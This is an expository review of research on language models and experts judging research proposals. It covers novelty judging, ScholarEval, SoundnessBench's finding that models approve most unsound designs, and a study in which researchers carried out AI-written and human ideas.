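A second set paired human ideas with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the research area and one attempt. The team assumed that the human ideas were more novel. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 of the pairs without knowing which idea was human. The professor chose the human idea every time, including in 25 pairs that the strongest judge had got wrong.

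The labels reflect reviewers' opinions, and reviewers can miss a source. The novel papers also had much higher ratings overall, so a model could get many pairs right by recognising general quality rather than novelty. Ai2 has released the program that builds the test (Wiggers, 2026, *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*). Other researchers can use it to make new versions from later conferences, which is useful because future models may have been trained on these reviews.

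Six models judged each pair six times, three times in each order. The table shows their accuracy, with ties counted as half correct. The standard prompt defines novelty and warns against rewarding trivial combinations of known methods. The other two prompts omit the definition. One says that conference reviewers found one idea novel and the other not, and asks which one they judged novel. The other just asks which idea is novel.

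| Model | Two human ideas, standard prompt | Human and AI idea, standard prompt | Human and AI idea, "judged novel" | Human and AI idea, "is novel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 57% | 66% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 72% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% | 88% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87% | 67% | 83% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 77% | 84% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 81% | 95% | 46% |

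All six models were about equally accurate on human ideas, but their accuracy varied widely when one of the ideas came from an AI. A model that judges human ideas well may therefore be unreliable on AI proposals.

The wording of the question also had a large effect. When the question didn't mention reviewers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 95% to 46%, and its verdict changed on 56% of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so this instability would be a problem even if some labels were wrong.

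Mentioning reviewers may have helped because it suggested that one of the ideas came from a successful paper, and the models could then try to spot that idea. Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas in one format to rule out differences in style, and the prompt's wording still had a large effect. But an idea's content could reveal where it came from.

Changing the judge's prompt can also change which of two idea-writing systems looks better. Sonnet 4.5 preferred Opus 4.5's ideas to its own in 38% of pairs with the standard prompt and in 67% when the prompt mentioned reviewers. Ties counted as losses for Opus 4.5, so some of the rise may come from fewer ties. For the other five judges, the rate differed by at most about 12 percentage points between prompts.

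The wording of an idea might also influence a judge. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) studied 99,245 journal articles and found that ChatGPT gave higher scores, especially for originality, to abstracts that claimed novelty. The articles that made these claims may have been more original, so the study doesn't show that the claims themselves raised the scores.

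#### Why related papers did not help much

Giving the models five related abstracts per idea raised accuracy by 11 points for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on the pairs that included an AI idea, but made no clear difference for the other four models. Bao and colleagues also found that retrieval brought model judges' ratings only slightly closer to scientists' ratings.

To find out why, Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which GPT-5.4 had judged a single idea correctly without the abstracts and incorrectly with them. In some, the model dismissed the rest of the idea as a minor extension because one paper was similar. In others, it matched each part of an idea to a different paper and rejected the combination, which human reviewers had praised.

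The abstracts could also make an old idea look new. One AI-written idea linked taste and smell to images, text and molecular structure. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 judged it a broad mixture of known parts. With them, it rated the idea novel because none of the five papers covered the whole idea. GPT-5.4 was prompted to judge novelty relative to those papers, which probably encouraged this mistake. The abstracts must have corrected some other verdicts, since GPT-5.4's overall score on single ideas rose slightly.

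GPT-5.6 Sol didn't solve the problem even with unlimited web searches. It did worse on single ideas than Opus 4.6 did with five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much. The comparison did not include GPT-5.6 Sol without search, so it doesn't show whether searching helped that model.

All searches also excluded papers from the six months before the conference deadline, to keep the judges from finding the submissions themselves. Reviewers could reject an idea because of a paper from those months, so the test may underestimate how useful a search is.

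Specialised tools did worse than a simple prompt. One tool, from *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* by Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, collects papers by keyword and passage, ranks them and compares the idea with the closest ones. On a set in which half the ideas were novel, its scores with GPT-5.4 imply that it called about 84% of them novel. The AI Scientist's novelty checker, using the same model, called about 7% novel. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), which used 1,381 ideas judged by experts, found that models tend to avoid both extremes when they give a score instead of a yes or no.

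### Following a claim through ScholarEval

Moussa and colleagues' tool, ScholarEval, writes detailed feedback instead of a verdict. Suppose the student with the medical-exam proposal writes: "Having a model object to its own draft will make it more accurate on medical exam questions, and nobody has tested this." The student also plans to ask the model each question five times and keep the most common answer. The papers in this example are invented.

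ScholarEval first lists the proposal's methods, which here are the objection step, the vote over five answers and the accuracy comparison. For each method, it searches an index of 286 million passages from research papers. It downloads the papers it finds, extracts their abstracts, methods and results, and has a language model discard irrelevant papers and summarise the rest. For the objection step, suppose two papers remain, one in which objections helped a model with arithmetic and another in which they led a model to abandon correct answers to trivia questions.

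The model then writes a review of the evidence for and against each method and suggests possible improvements. Here it would cite the arithmetic paper as support and the trivia paper as a contradiction, and it might suggest counting how often an objection turns a right answer into a wrong one. The evidence makes the student's prediction plausible but not certain.

A separate module checks which parts of the proposal are new. It lists the proposal's possible contributions, such as its technique and its application, and searches for abstracts related to each. The model rates each abstract's relevance from 1 to 5. If a paper scores at least 3, the module also searches for similar papers and the works it cites. The model then compares the proposal with the most relevant papers on each kind of contribution. If one of them used objections on law exams, the technique is not new, but its application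 to medicine might be. The student should replace "nobody has tested this" with "we found no test on medical exam questions".

Moussa and colleagues call ScholarEval's review of methods a soundness check, but it mainly covers whether similar methods have worked before. ScholarEval could therefore find plenty of support for the objection step without flagging that the student's design doesn't control for longer answers.

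#### How the team tested it

Moussa and colleagues compared ScholarEval's feedback on 117 ideas in AI, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology with peer reviews of the same ideas. A model extracted the ideas and 1,076 review comments from papers and their published reviews, and six experts corrected the results. Another model then scored from 1 to 5 how well the feedback covered each comment. The best version of ScholarEval averaged 2.77, ahead of 2.33 for the best alternative, but it missed much of what reviewers had said. False criticisms don't lower the score.

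In a blind study, 18 researchers submitted their own ideas and completed 46 evaluations of feedback from either ScholarEval or OpenAI Deep Research. Those who used ScholarEval found 2.7 references per idea that they would use in their research, compared with 1.1 for Deep Research. They also rated ScholarEval higher on five other qualities, including usefulness and engagement with the literature. The Deep Research version ran on o4-mini, a small model from 2025, so newer systems may have closed the gap. Participants could submit ideas they had already published, but the team did not compare the feedback with any experimental results, so the study does not show whether the feedback was right about which methods would work.

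### What a search cannot settle

A literature search can't find unpublished work. Another laboratory may have tried the student's method and dropped it when it failed, or may have a paper under review. Specialists sometimes know about such work, so it is worth asking one before starting an expensive project.

A search can also miss a paper that describes the same idea in different words. A paper that calls the objection step "adversarial self-review" might not appear in a search for "objections". When Gupta and Pruthi gave OpenScholar the documents with confirmed scores of 4 or 5, it found the source of only one of them.

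Papers from different fields are especially likely to use different words for the same idea. Liu and colleagues therefore score novelty separately against papers on the same kind of problem and against all papers in their collection. Describing each step of a method in plain words, without its invented name, should make a match easier to find.

Finally, evidence for each part of a method doesn't show that the parts work together. Suppose earlier studies found that objections raise accuracy by four points and that voting over five answers also raises it by four. If both correct the same careless mistakes, using them together might gain only four points, and the student would have to run the experiment to find out.

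## SoundnessBench: can models reject a flawed design before it is run?

A proposal can fit the literature and still plan an experiment that cannot support its conclusion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can spot such flaws from the plan alone. Twelve models judged 1,099 proposals rebuilt from conference papers that reviewers had scored for soundness. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals on average. With a stricter prompt, they approved only 19.9%, but they also rejected most of the sound proposals.

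### Proposals rebuilt from conference papers

The papers were submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR from 2022 to 2026, where reviewers score soundness on a scale up to 4. Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 submissions and kept those whose reviewers largely agreed. They labelled a paper sound if its average score was above 3 and unsound if it was below 2, and dropped the rest. That left 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals, each labelled from about four reviews.

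A language model then extracted the research plan from each paper, keeping the authors' wording where possible. Its instructions were to leave out results, conclusions and phrases such as "we show". One unsound proposal, which its reviewers scored 1.0, replaces the usual functions inside a neural network with the absolute value function and tests this only on small images of handwritten digits. A sound one, which scored 3.25, tests a theory about which parameters of a statistical model researchers can recover from data. It fits the model to simulated datasets of increasing size.

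To check the extraction, GPT-5.4 split each plan into single factual claims. A search retrieved the relevant passages of the paper, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether they supported each claim. All 17 claims from the statistical proposal passed. People who audited some of the proposals found no leaked results in 92.3% of checks and considered the label defensible in 84.6%, so perhaps one label in six or seven is doubtful.

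### Experts who saw only the plan

The reviewers had read the full papers, so a low score might reflect weak results or exaggerated claims that don't appear in the plan. To test how much this mattered, Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the papers. They don't report how often these judgments agreed with the labels based on reviewers' scores, but the counts can be inferred from their other results.

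| | Experts: sound | Experts: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: sound | 69 | 50 |
| Reviewers: unsound | 17 | 191 |

The experts' labels match the reviewers' for 260 proposals, or 80%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.53. In most disagreements, the experts were stricter. They rejected 42% of the proposals that reviewers had found sound and accepted 8% of those that reviewers had found unsound. This may be because a short plan lacks details that convinced the reviewers, or because good results made the reviewers more forgiving.

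Under the standard prompt, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals that the experts labeled unsound. On the same 327 proposals, they approved 65.3% of those that the reviewers labeled unsound. Both rates are lower than the 74.0% for the whole benchmark, so the models were less lenient on this subset whichever labels are used. Because the two sets of labels give nearly the same rate, reviewers having seen the results can't explain the approval bias.

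Reviewers also make other kinds of mistakes. *PaperCritic* (2026) examined review comments by people and models on 989 earlier ICLR papers and classed 25.9% of the comments as clearly unsound. People had written most of these. Keeping only papers whose reviewers agreed should remove some of these mistakes, but not the ones that reviewers share.

### Approvals and rejections under two prompts

The standard prompt asks for a detailed justification and then a verdict of "low" or "high". "Low" is for vague hypotheses, missing controls or fundamental flaws, and "high" is for rigorous, controlled experiments. The strict prompt tells the model to choose "low" by default, including when information is incomplete. The table shows both kinds of error for seven of the 12 models Ho and colleagues tested, and the average for all 12.

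| Model | Unsound approved, standard | Sound rejected, standard | Unsound approved, strict | Sound rejected, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 25.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 2.8% | 27.8% | 33.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 3.9% | 10.9% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% | 1.9% | 23.6% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 1.1% | 12.9% | 75.0% |
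| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 0.6% | 60.7% | 23.9% |
| Average of 12 | 74.0% | 8.2% | 19.9% | 63.8% |

The strict prompt made the average model reject more proposals of both kinds, sound and unsound, but did not make it better at telling them apart. Under the standard prompt, it approved 92% of sound proposals and 74% of unsound ones, a difference of 18 points. Under the strict prompt, it approved 36% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones, a difference of 16 points.

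Models reacted very differently to the strict prompt. GPT-5.4 was the most discerning model under the standard prompt but rejected every proposal under the strict one. A plan condensed from a paper always leaves something out, so GPT-5.4 may have taken the instruction about incomplete information literally. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were more balanced under the strict prompt than under the standard one. Anyone using a model as a filter would have to test the prompt on proposals of known quality first, and test it again after switching models.

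With the strict prompt, the models may be catching some real flaws that the reviewers missed, but two checks suggest that this does not explain most of their rejections of sound proposals. The models rejected 61.3% of the sound proposals whose papers ICLR had selected for a talk or a spotlight, only slightly below the rate in the full set. They also recognised as sound only 32.5% of the proposals that experts had accepted from the plan alone.

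Model judges are too lenient in some fields and too strict in others. In *QEDBENCH*, a test on university-level mathematics, Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8% of flawed proofs. But *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that models reviewing code for hardware designs rarely missed bugs and routinely rejected correct code. Asking those models for their reasoning before the verdict helped most. The standard prompt in SoundnessBench already does this, so it doesn't eliminate leniency.

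### What the filter does to 100 proposals

Suppose a laboratory has 100 proposals in the benchmark's proportions, about 58 sound and 42 unsound. The table shows what would remain after different filters. The percentages were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Filter | Approved | Sound ones among them | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| Average model, standard prompt | 84 | 54 | 63% |
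| Average model, strict prompt | 29 | 21 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 58 | 44 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, strict prompt | 45 | 35 | 78% |
| Length of the proposal only | 54 | 37 | 68% |

If the laboratory can run only ten proposals and picks them at random from the approved ones, about six will be sound with the standard prompt and about seven with the strict prompt. Without any filter, about six would be sound.

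If a laboratory can run every proposal it approves, switching from the strict prompt to the standard one adds about 32 sound proposals and 23 unsound ones. The switch is worthwhile unless an unsound run loses more than about 1.4 times what a sound run gains. The standard prompt is better when experiments take little time and money, but the strict prompt may be better when each one takes months.

The length rule in the last row is one of several crude baselines that Ho and colleagues included. It rejects too many sound proposals, whereas the models accept too many unsound ones, so they reasonably conclude that the models aren't just reacting to length. But the rule also separates sound from unsound proposals slightly better than the average model does under the standard prompt. Its threshold was based on the average lengths of the two groups in the benchmark, which gave it an advantage.

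These shares depend on how many proposals in the pool are sound. If only 20 of the 100 were sound and the error rates stayed the same, 24% of the approved proposals would be sound under the standard prompt and 31% under the strict one. An agent that writes thousands of ideas could easily produce a pool like that.

### Why flawed designs pass

The models do take the experiments into account. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced their datasets and metrics with ones from an unrelated field, as if the medical-exam student planned to measure accuracy on street photographs. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

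The flaws in real proposals are subtler, and a model may notice one without giving it enough weight. One proposal, MUTUD, trains a speech system on sound and video and then runs it on only one of the two. This should make the system more efficient, but the listed metrics don't include efficiency. GPT-5.4 pointed this out and approved the proposal anyway, while Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the efficiency measurements might be "implicitly covered". Another proposal, FreeLM, compares a model trained on the test tasks' own training data with models that had no such training. GPT-5.4 raised doubts about fairness but judged the proposal favorably because of its familiar benchmarks and the number of additional experiments.

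Larger models were no stricter. In the Qwen3.5 family, a 2-billion-parameter model rejected 31.0% of unsound proposals, while a 35-billion-parameter model rejected 19.2%. The bias also does not seem to come mainly from training chatbots to be agreeable, since a version of the larger model without that training rejected 19.0%.

Ho and colleagues also tried ScholarEval, which uses retrieved papers to score proposals from 0 to 10, on 350 proposals. With a cut-off of 7, it approved 97% of the unsound proposals. With a cut-off of 8, it rejected 34% of the unsound ones and 27% of the sound ones. Ho and colleagues call this a modest improvement because the errors are more balanced. But 73% of the proposals approved at that cut-off were sound, only slightly more than the 71% among all 350. The strict prompt approved only about 75 of the same proposals, but 87% of those were sound.

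#### Could the models have seen the papers?

ICLR papers and reviews are public, so some models may have been trained on them. Ho and colleagues argue that having memorized the reviews would make it easier for a model to reject unsound proposals, so the true bias would be worse than the measured one. But a model might instead have memorized the paper, where the authors describe their method as a success, and that could push it towards approval.

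The team has better evidence against both possibilities. It took models whose training data ended before the 2026 submissions and tested them on those submissions alone. These models approved 77.5% of the unsound proposals, compared with 73.9% on the full benchmark. Removing the names of methods and other identifying phrases changed the results by only about one percentage point.

### Middling proposals and AI-written ones

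Ho and colleagues made the task easier by dropping papers with average scores between 2 and 3. The models only had to separate clearly good work from clearly bad work, and they still did poorly. They would probably be less accurate on middling proposals, which are common in real pools of proposals. Middling proposals also have no obviously correct verdict, so a yes-or-no filter may be the wrong tool for them.

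People devised the research plans in SoundnessBench, and the plans were extracted only after the work was finished. Authors choose which experiments to report after seeing the results, so even a weak project can look tidier in a paper than it did as a proposal. AI-written proposals may have different flaws. AI reviewers may also judge them more leniently, given how strongly those in the Kavli IPMU study preferred AI-written plans. SoundnessBench can't test either possibility because it contains no AI-written proposals.

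The benchmark also covers only machine learning, and the models' leniency varied by topic within it. They approved about 50% of unsound proposals that applied machine learning to neuroscience and cognitive science, and 89% of those that applied it to vision, audio and language.

### Newer models

The October 2026 version of SoundnessBench still tests the original 12 models, the newest of which date from early 2026. Later models do much better on similar tasks. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from highly rated machine-learning papers and had a model add one methodological flaw to each, producing 1,858 pairs. To succeed on a pair, the model being tested had to pick the sounder version in both orders of presentation, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 43% of pairs and the newer Claude Opus 5 on 77.9%.

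Part of that gain has little to do with finding flaws, because Opus 4.6 was the model most swayed by the order of the two proposals. Order has no effect when a model scores one proposal at a time, as in SoundnessBench, but the task is harder in other ways because the model can't compare two versions to locate the flaw. When Opus 5 scored the proposals separately, it gave the original the higher score 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the remaining errors come from the test itself, since human checkers' verdicts imply that only about 86% of the planted flaws clearly made the design worse.

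Reviews of finished papers have improved even faster. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report that in early 2025 the best models found about 30% of the errors in policy evaluation papers, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Newer models also seem to raise few false alarms. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), less than 9% of most systems' criticisms of clean astrophysics papers were clearly false.

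Current models would therefore probably approve fewer of the unsound proposals in SoundnessBench, but it is harder to guess how many sound ones they would reject. A reviewer can check a finished paper's claims against its data and results, whereas a proposal leaves many details open. A model that treats every omission as a flaw will reject nearly everything, as GPT-5.4 did.

Ebadian and colleagues found that models did better when the prompt said that one of the two designs contained a flaw, and better still when it named the type of flaw. This remedy is promising, but the same problem limits it, because nobody knows in advance whether a single proposal has a flaw. Saying that it does would probably lead the model to reject sound designs too. A safer prompt would ask about specific problems, such as whether the comparison is fair or whether the metrics cover every claim, and let the model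 answer that it found none.

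## Forty-three researchers carry out the rated ideas

An expert can correctly judge that a proposal is well grounded and sound but still be wrong about whether its method will work. To test how well early ratings hold up, Si and colleagues paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas that experts had scored in the 2024 study. The AI ideas had scored higher than the human ones on novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness and overall quality before the experiments, but no longer did afterwards. The ideation-execution gap is the change in an idea's scores between the written proposal and the finished project.

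### Assignment, work and review

Each participant first named the topics they wanted to work on. The team then gave them a random idea on one of those topics, without revealing whether a person or an AI had written it. Random assignment kept participants from choosing the most promising ideas. In the end, 24 people completed projects based on AI ideas and 19 completed projects based on human ones.

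Participants had three months to run the experiments, write a paper of at least four pages and hand in their code. The work took about 103 hours on average. Participants earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, and the team covered their computing costs. They could also keep their projects, and several turned them into paper submissions.

The team prohibited substantial changes to the methods so that the study would test the original ideas and not the participants' improvements. Participants could change details such as datasets, models and baselines, but had to list every change for the team to check.

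Then 58 NLP researchers, more than ten of whom had also reviewed ideas in the first study, wrote 181 blind reviews, four or five per project. They used a similar form to the old one, but rated soundness instead of feasibility and judged effectiveness from the results instead of predicting it. For effectiveness, a 3 means the method did about as well as existing ones, a 5 means the results were mixed, and an 8 means the method was clearly and consistently better.

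### Scores before and after

The table shows average scores out of 10, with each idea counted once.

| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
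| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Ratings fell further for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four qualities, and each difference is statistically significant (p-values between 0.001 and 0.025).

The study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it does not establish that they ended up worse than the human ideas. The human ideas' final scores were higher on every quality, by 0.17 to 0.66 points, but none of these differences is significant when each idea counts once. When each review counts separately, the human ideas are significantly ahead on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, but reviews of the same project are not independent because all its reviewers see the same results. Before the study, Si and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the final scores would differ, and they acknowledge that they could not confirm it.

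Both groups averaged below 5 for effectiveness, so the typical method did not consistently beat its baselines. Human ideas averaged about 4 overall, a score that means rejection from a major AI conference. Thane, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, doubts that AI would show any ability to innovate by matching such a low standard.

Thane also looked at the highest scores, which matter more than the average to a laboratory that keeps only a few ideas. Three of the 96 reviews of AI projects gave an overall score of 7, which means a major conference would accept the work, and none gave a higher score. Each 7 may reflect its reviewer's enthusiasm more than an exceptional idea.

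### Two projects whose ranking reversed

Si and colleagues published eight randomly chosen projects in full. One of the human ideas was a way to make a chatbot act as if it had never learned about a dangerous subject. The method gives several copies of the model different jobs, such as identifying questions about the subject, deflecting them, and checking the replies. It requires no retraining. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, a small model's accuracy on cybersecurity questions fell from 49.5% to 24.6%, about what guessing would give. Its accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%.

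One AI idea was a method for summarising long documents. As the model writes, it rates the relevance of each passage in the source and drops the least relevant ones. The resulting summaries were about as good as those from a model that read the whole document, scoring 27.2 against 27.4 on a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary. One reviewer objected that the method needed a lot of computing power.

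| Project | Effectiveness, predicted | Effectiveness, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that hides knowledge (human) | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Summaries that drop passages (AI) | 5.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The early reviewers had preferred the AI idea by 1.5 points overall. They predicted its effectiveness almost exactly, but badly underestimated the human idea.

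Other human ideas failed. One had models solve mathematics problems using stored solutions to smaller problems. On one set of difficult problems, this lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 58% to 43%, and reviewers gave the project an overall score of 3.0. The participant's abstract still reported that the method improved accuracy, but accuracy rose for only one of the three models, by at most two percentage points.

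### Early scores did not predict later ones

A laboratory choosing among AI ideas needs ratings that predict which will do best. The table shows how well early scores correlated with later scores on the same quality within each group.

| Quality | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

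None of these correlations is clearly different from zero. Even the −0.32 correlation for excitement has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.64 to 0.09, so it is not good evidence that exciting AI ideas turn out worse. For the AI ideas' overall scores, the interval is about −0.48 to 0.32. Early ratings might therefore have some predictive value, but probably not much.

Random error in the early ratings must account for some of this, since each idea had only a few reviewers and they often disagreed. A larger panel would average out some of this disagreement, but it would not help if reviewers as a group overlook what determines whether a method works.

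Reviewers predicted the human ideas' average effectiveness almost exactly, but they could barely predict which of those ideas would work best (a correlation of 0.02).

### Why the scores fell

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' written comments by subject. Before the experiments, reviewers often scored ideas on the assumption that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea for reducing social bias would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. The finished project scored 4.0 overall.

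Reviewers of the finished projects almost always discussed the results. One gave an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low score because it hardly improved on a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also objected to weak baselines, unusual metrics and high computing requirements. Those who rated the proposals could have found some of these problems in the step-by-step experiment plans, but they seldom mentioned them. Si and colleagues did list missing baselines and misused datasets among the complaints about AI ideas in their 2024 paper.

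The comparison exaggerates how much reviewers' priorities changed. It counts a subject if any review of an idea mentions it, and each finished project had more reviews. Reviewers also spent longer on the finished projects, about 52 minutes compared with 32. More subjects would therefore have come up even if reviewers had cared about the same things. The correlation between effectiveness and the overall score was nearly the same in both rounds (0.64 and 0.65). Reviewers seem to have given effectiveness similar weight each time, though in the first round they had to guess how effective an idea would be.

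The human ideas lost 0.63 points overall, which may be roughly the effect of stricter reviewing. The AI ideas lost 1.35 points more than that. Stricter reviewing alone can't explain the difference, because it applied to both groups. Perhaps early reviewers gave the AI ideas too much credit for their extra length and detail, an advantage that disappeared when participants wrote up every project as a short paper in their own words.

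The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since running an experiment does not make an idea less original. Later reviewers had more time and may have found earlier papers that the first reviewers missed, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did with proposals from the same agent. Poor results may also have made reviewers less generous across all criteria. Ideas whose effectiveness scores fell further also tended to fall further on novelty (correlation 0.43).

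### What the participants changed

Participants made an average of 2.9 changes to each human idea and 3.1 to each AI idea. The table shows five of the eight kinds of change.

| Change | 19 human ideas | 24 AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Different datasets | 11 | 18 |
| Different metrics | 5 | 13 |
| Automatic evaluation instead of human evaluation | 0 | 6 |
| Different models | 10 | 12 |
| Prompts written or revised | 13 | 7 |

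Some changes corrected errors in the AI proposals. One proposal named a dataset that does not exist. Another planned to measure factual accuracy, although its method was meant to reduce bias. A third included a baseline that could not run on a commercial model because it requires access to the model's internal workings. Participants also had to fill in details that human writers had left out, especially the exact wording of prompts.

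Thane argues that such fixes can require good research judgment and probably helped the AI ideas more than the human ones. The human writers would have made the fixes themselves if they had run their own projects, but a language model might not have. If so, the AI ideas would have done even worse without human help. This concern was reasonable for models from 2024, though current agents may be better at correcting their own plans.

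#### The missing human evaluations

Six of the AI ideas required people to judge the models' answers, and participants switched to automatic evaluation to save time and money. One, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", called for recruiting native speakers and cultural experts. An early reviewer thought the recruits' analysis could be a major contribution. The participant used a model judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that it was hard to tell whether the answers had really become more culturally appropriate.

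These changes do not seem to explain the AI ideas' large drop. Without the six ideas, the AI ideas' average drop is slightly larger on every quality, including the overall score, which falls by 2.01 points instead of 1.98. All four differences from the human ideas remain significant. The six must have fallen slightly less than the other 18, by about 1.88 points overall.

### Other possible explanations

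Some of the drop could be regression to the mean. A high average from two or three reviewers is partly luck, and a second set of reviewers will usually give a lower one. If the AI ideas in this study happened to get lucky early scores, their scores would have fallen even if reviewers had rated the same text again.

The next table shows how much higher the AI ideas scored than the human ones, both among all the ideas in the 2024 study and among those that were executed. Negative numbers mean the AI ideas scored lower. The first column gives a range because Si and colleagues had two sets of AI ideas in 2024.

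| Quality | All ideas in 2024 | Executed ideas, before | Executed ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.76 to 0.92 | 0.87 | −0.17 |
| Excitement | 0.62 to 0.89 | 1.25 | −0.59 |
| Effectiveness | 0.38 to 0.47 | 1.17 | −0.66 |
| Overall | 0.14 to 0.63 | 0.79 | −0.56 |

Before execution, the AI ideas' lead over human ideas in expected effectiveness was larger among the executed ideas than among all ideas. The executed AI ideas averaged 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas, while the executed human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all human ideas. Random assignment can easily produce an imbalance like this in such a small sample.

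If the imbalance was entirely luck, regression to the mean would explain about 40% of the difference between the two groups' drops in effectiveness. It could explain between 12% and 48% of the difference in overall scores, but almost none of the difference in novelty, where the executed ideas were typical. The true gap in effectiveness is therefore probably smaller than the published one. The AI ideas still lost their lead on every quality, even compared with the smaller lead in the full 2024 study. But Si and colleagues did not adjust for the imbalance, and some of the smaller differences might not have been statistically significant if they had.

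Stricter reviewers in the second round would not explain the gap. The reviewers did not know where the ideas came from, so a stricter panel should have lowered both groups' scores, but the human ideas scored almost the same as before on three of the four qualities. The second panel might have had different tastes, and perhaps liked unusual methods less, but it came from a similar group of researchers.

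The participants who carried out the AI ideas also don't seem to have been less skilled. They had a median of 11 papers, compared with 5 for those with human ideas, and said they knew their topics slightly better. But they spent less time on their projects, an average of 94 hours compared with 113. That could have hurt the results, or they may have had less to do once a method had clearly failed.

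Reviewers also rated the two groups' code equally good and the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.42 out of 10 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ones). A 6 means that the core idea is intact but some details have changed noticeably. The final scores therefore apply to slightly altered versions of the ideas the first reviewers rated.

An effect from dropouts is harder to rule out. Of the 66 people who began, 23 did not finish, one because of the idea and the other 22 for personal reasons. But people may be quicker to leave for personal reasons when a project is going badly. If participants abandoned weak human ideas more often than weak AI ideas, the remaining human projects would look too good. There is no obvious reason why they would, since they did not know who had written their ideas, but Si and colleagues do not report how many of the 23 had AI ideas.

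The gap could be larger or smaller for current systems or for research on subjects other than prompting.

### What the study says about feasibility

Only one idea proved too vague to carry out. The participant would have had to invent the details of the method, so the team stopped the project. It had deliberately limited the ideas to projects that people could finish within three months. It also paid for computing and let participants replace unsuitable datasets and models. Under those conditions, almost any idea with a clear method was feasible, so the result is weak evidence that both people and AI systems nearly always propose feasible research.

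The study also cannot show whether early feasibility ratings are accurate, because almost no project failed for being infeasible. A proper test would need some ideas that participants could not complete with the resources they had, and a record of what stopped them.

The six replaced evaluations are more informative about feasibility. Si and colleagues had asked the human writers and the AI for ideas that someone could carry out within three months, but a quarter of the AI ideas included human evaluations that participants found too expensive or slow. None of the human ideas had this problem. If it were equally common in both groups, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 3% of the time. All six projects count as finished, even though nobody ran the original evaluations.

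## HARPA: expert ratings followed by runs on an automated agent

Vasu and colleagues had experts rate 80 AI-written proposals, half from their own system, HARPA, and half from the Stanford agent of the 2024 study, which they call AI-Researcher. They then ran the same proposals on the agent CodeScientist, which failed on many of them. These conditions were harsher than those in Si and colleagues' execution study, in which almost every project was feasible.

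HARPA's proposals scored higher on feasibility than AI-Researcher's, and more of them ran as planned. Vasu and colleagues conclude that "expert feasibility judgments track with actual execution success". However, they compare only the two systems' totals, and HARPA received help that AI-Researcher did not.

### How HARPA writes a proposal

HARPA starts from one published paper and follows a chain of later papers, each citing and building on the one before. In *HypER*, Vasu, Basu and colleagues described an earlier system that also does this. HARPA then uses GPT-4o to draft a rough hypothesis from the chain. GPT-4o writes at least 20 questions about the draft, such as how to measure each variable, and answers them using passages from related papers.

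Next, HARPA lists the variables in the hypothesis and the options that earlier researchers tried for each. For a hypothesis about scheduling jobs in a factory, the list included energy use, total completion time and three traditional scheduling rules that could serve as baselines. GPT-4o picks a combination that researchers have not explored much in those papers, and CodeScientist's planning step turns it into detailed instructions for an experiment.

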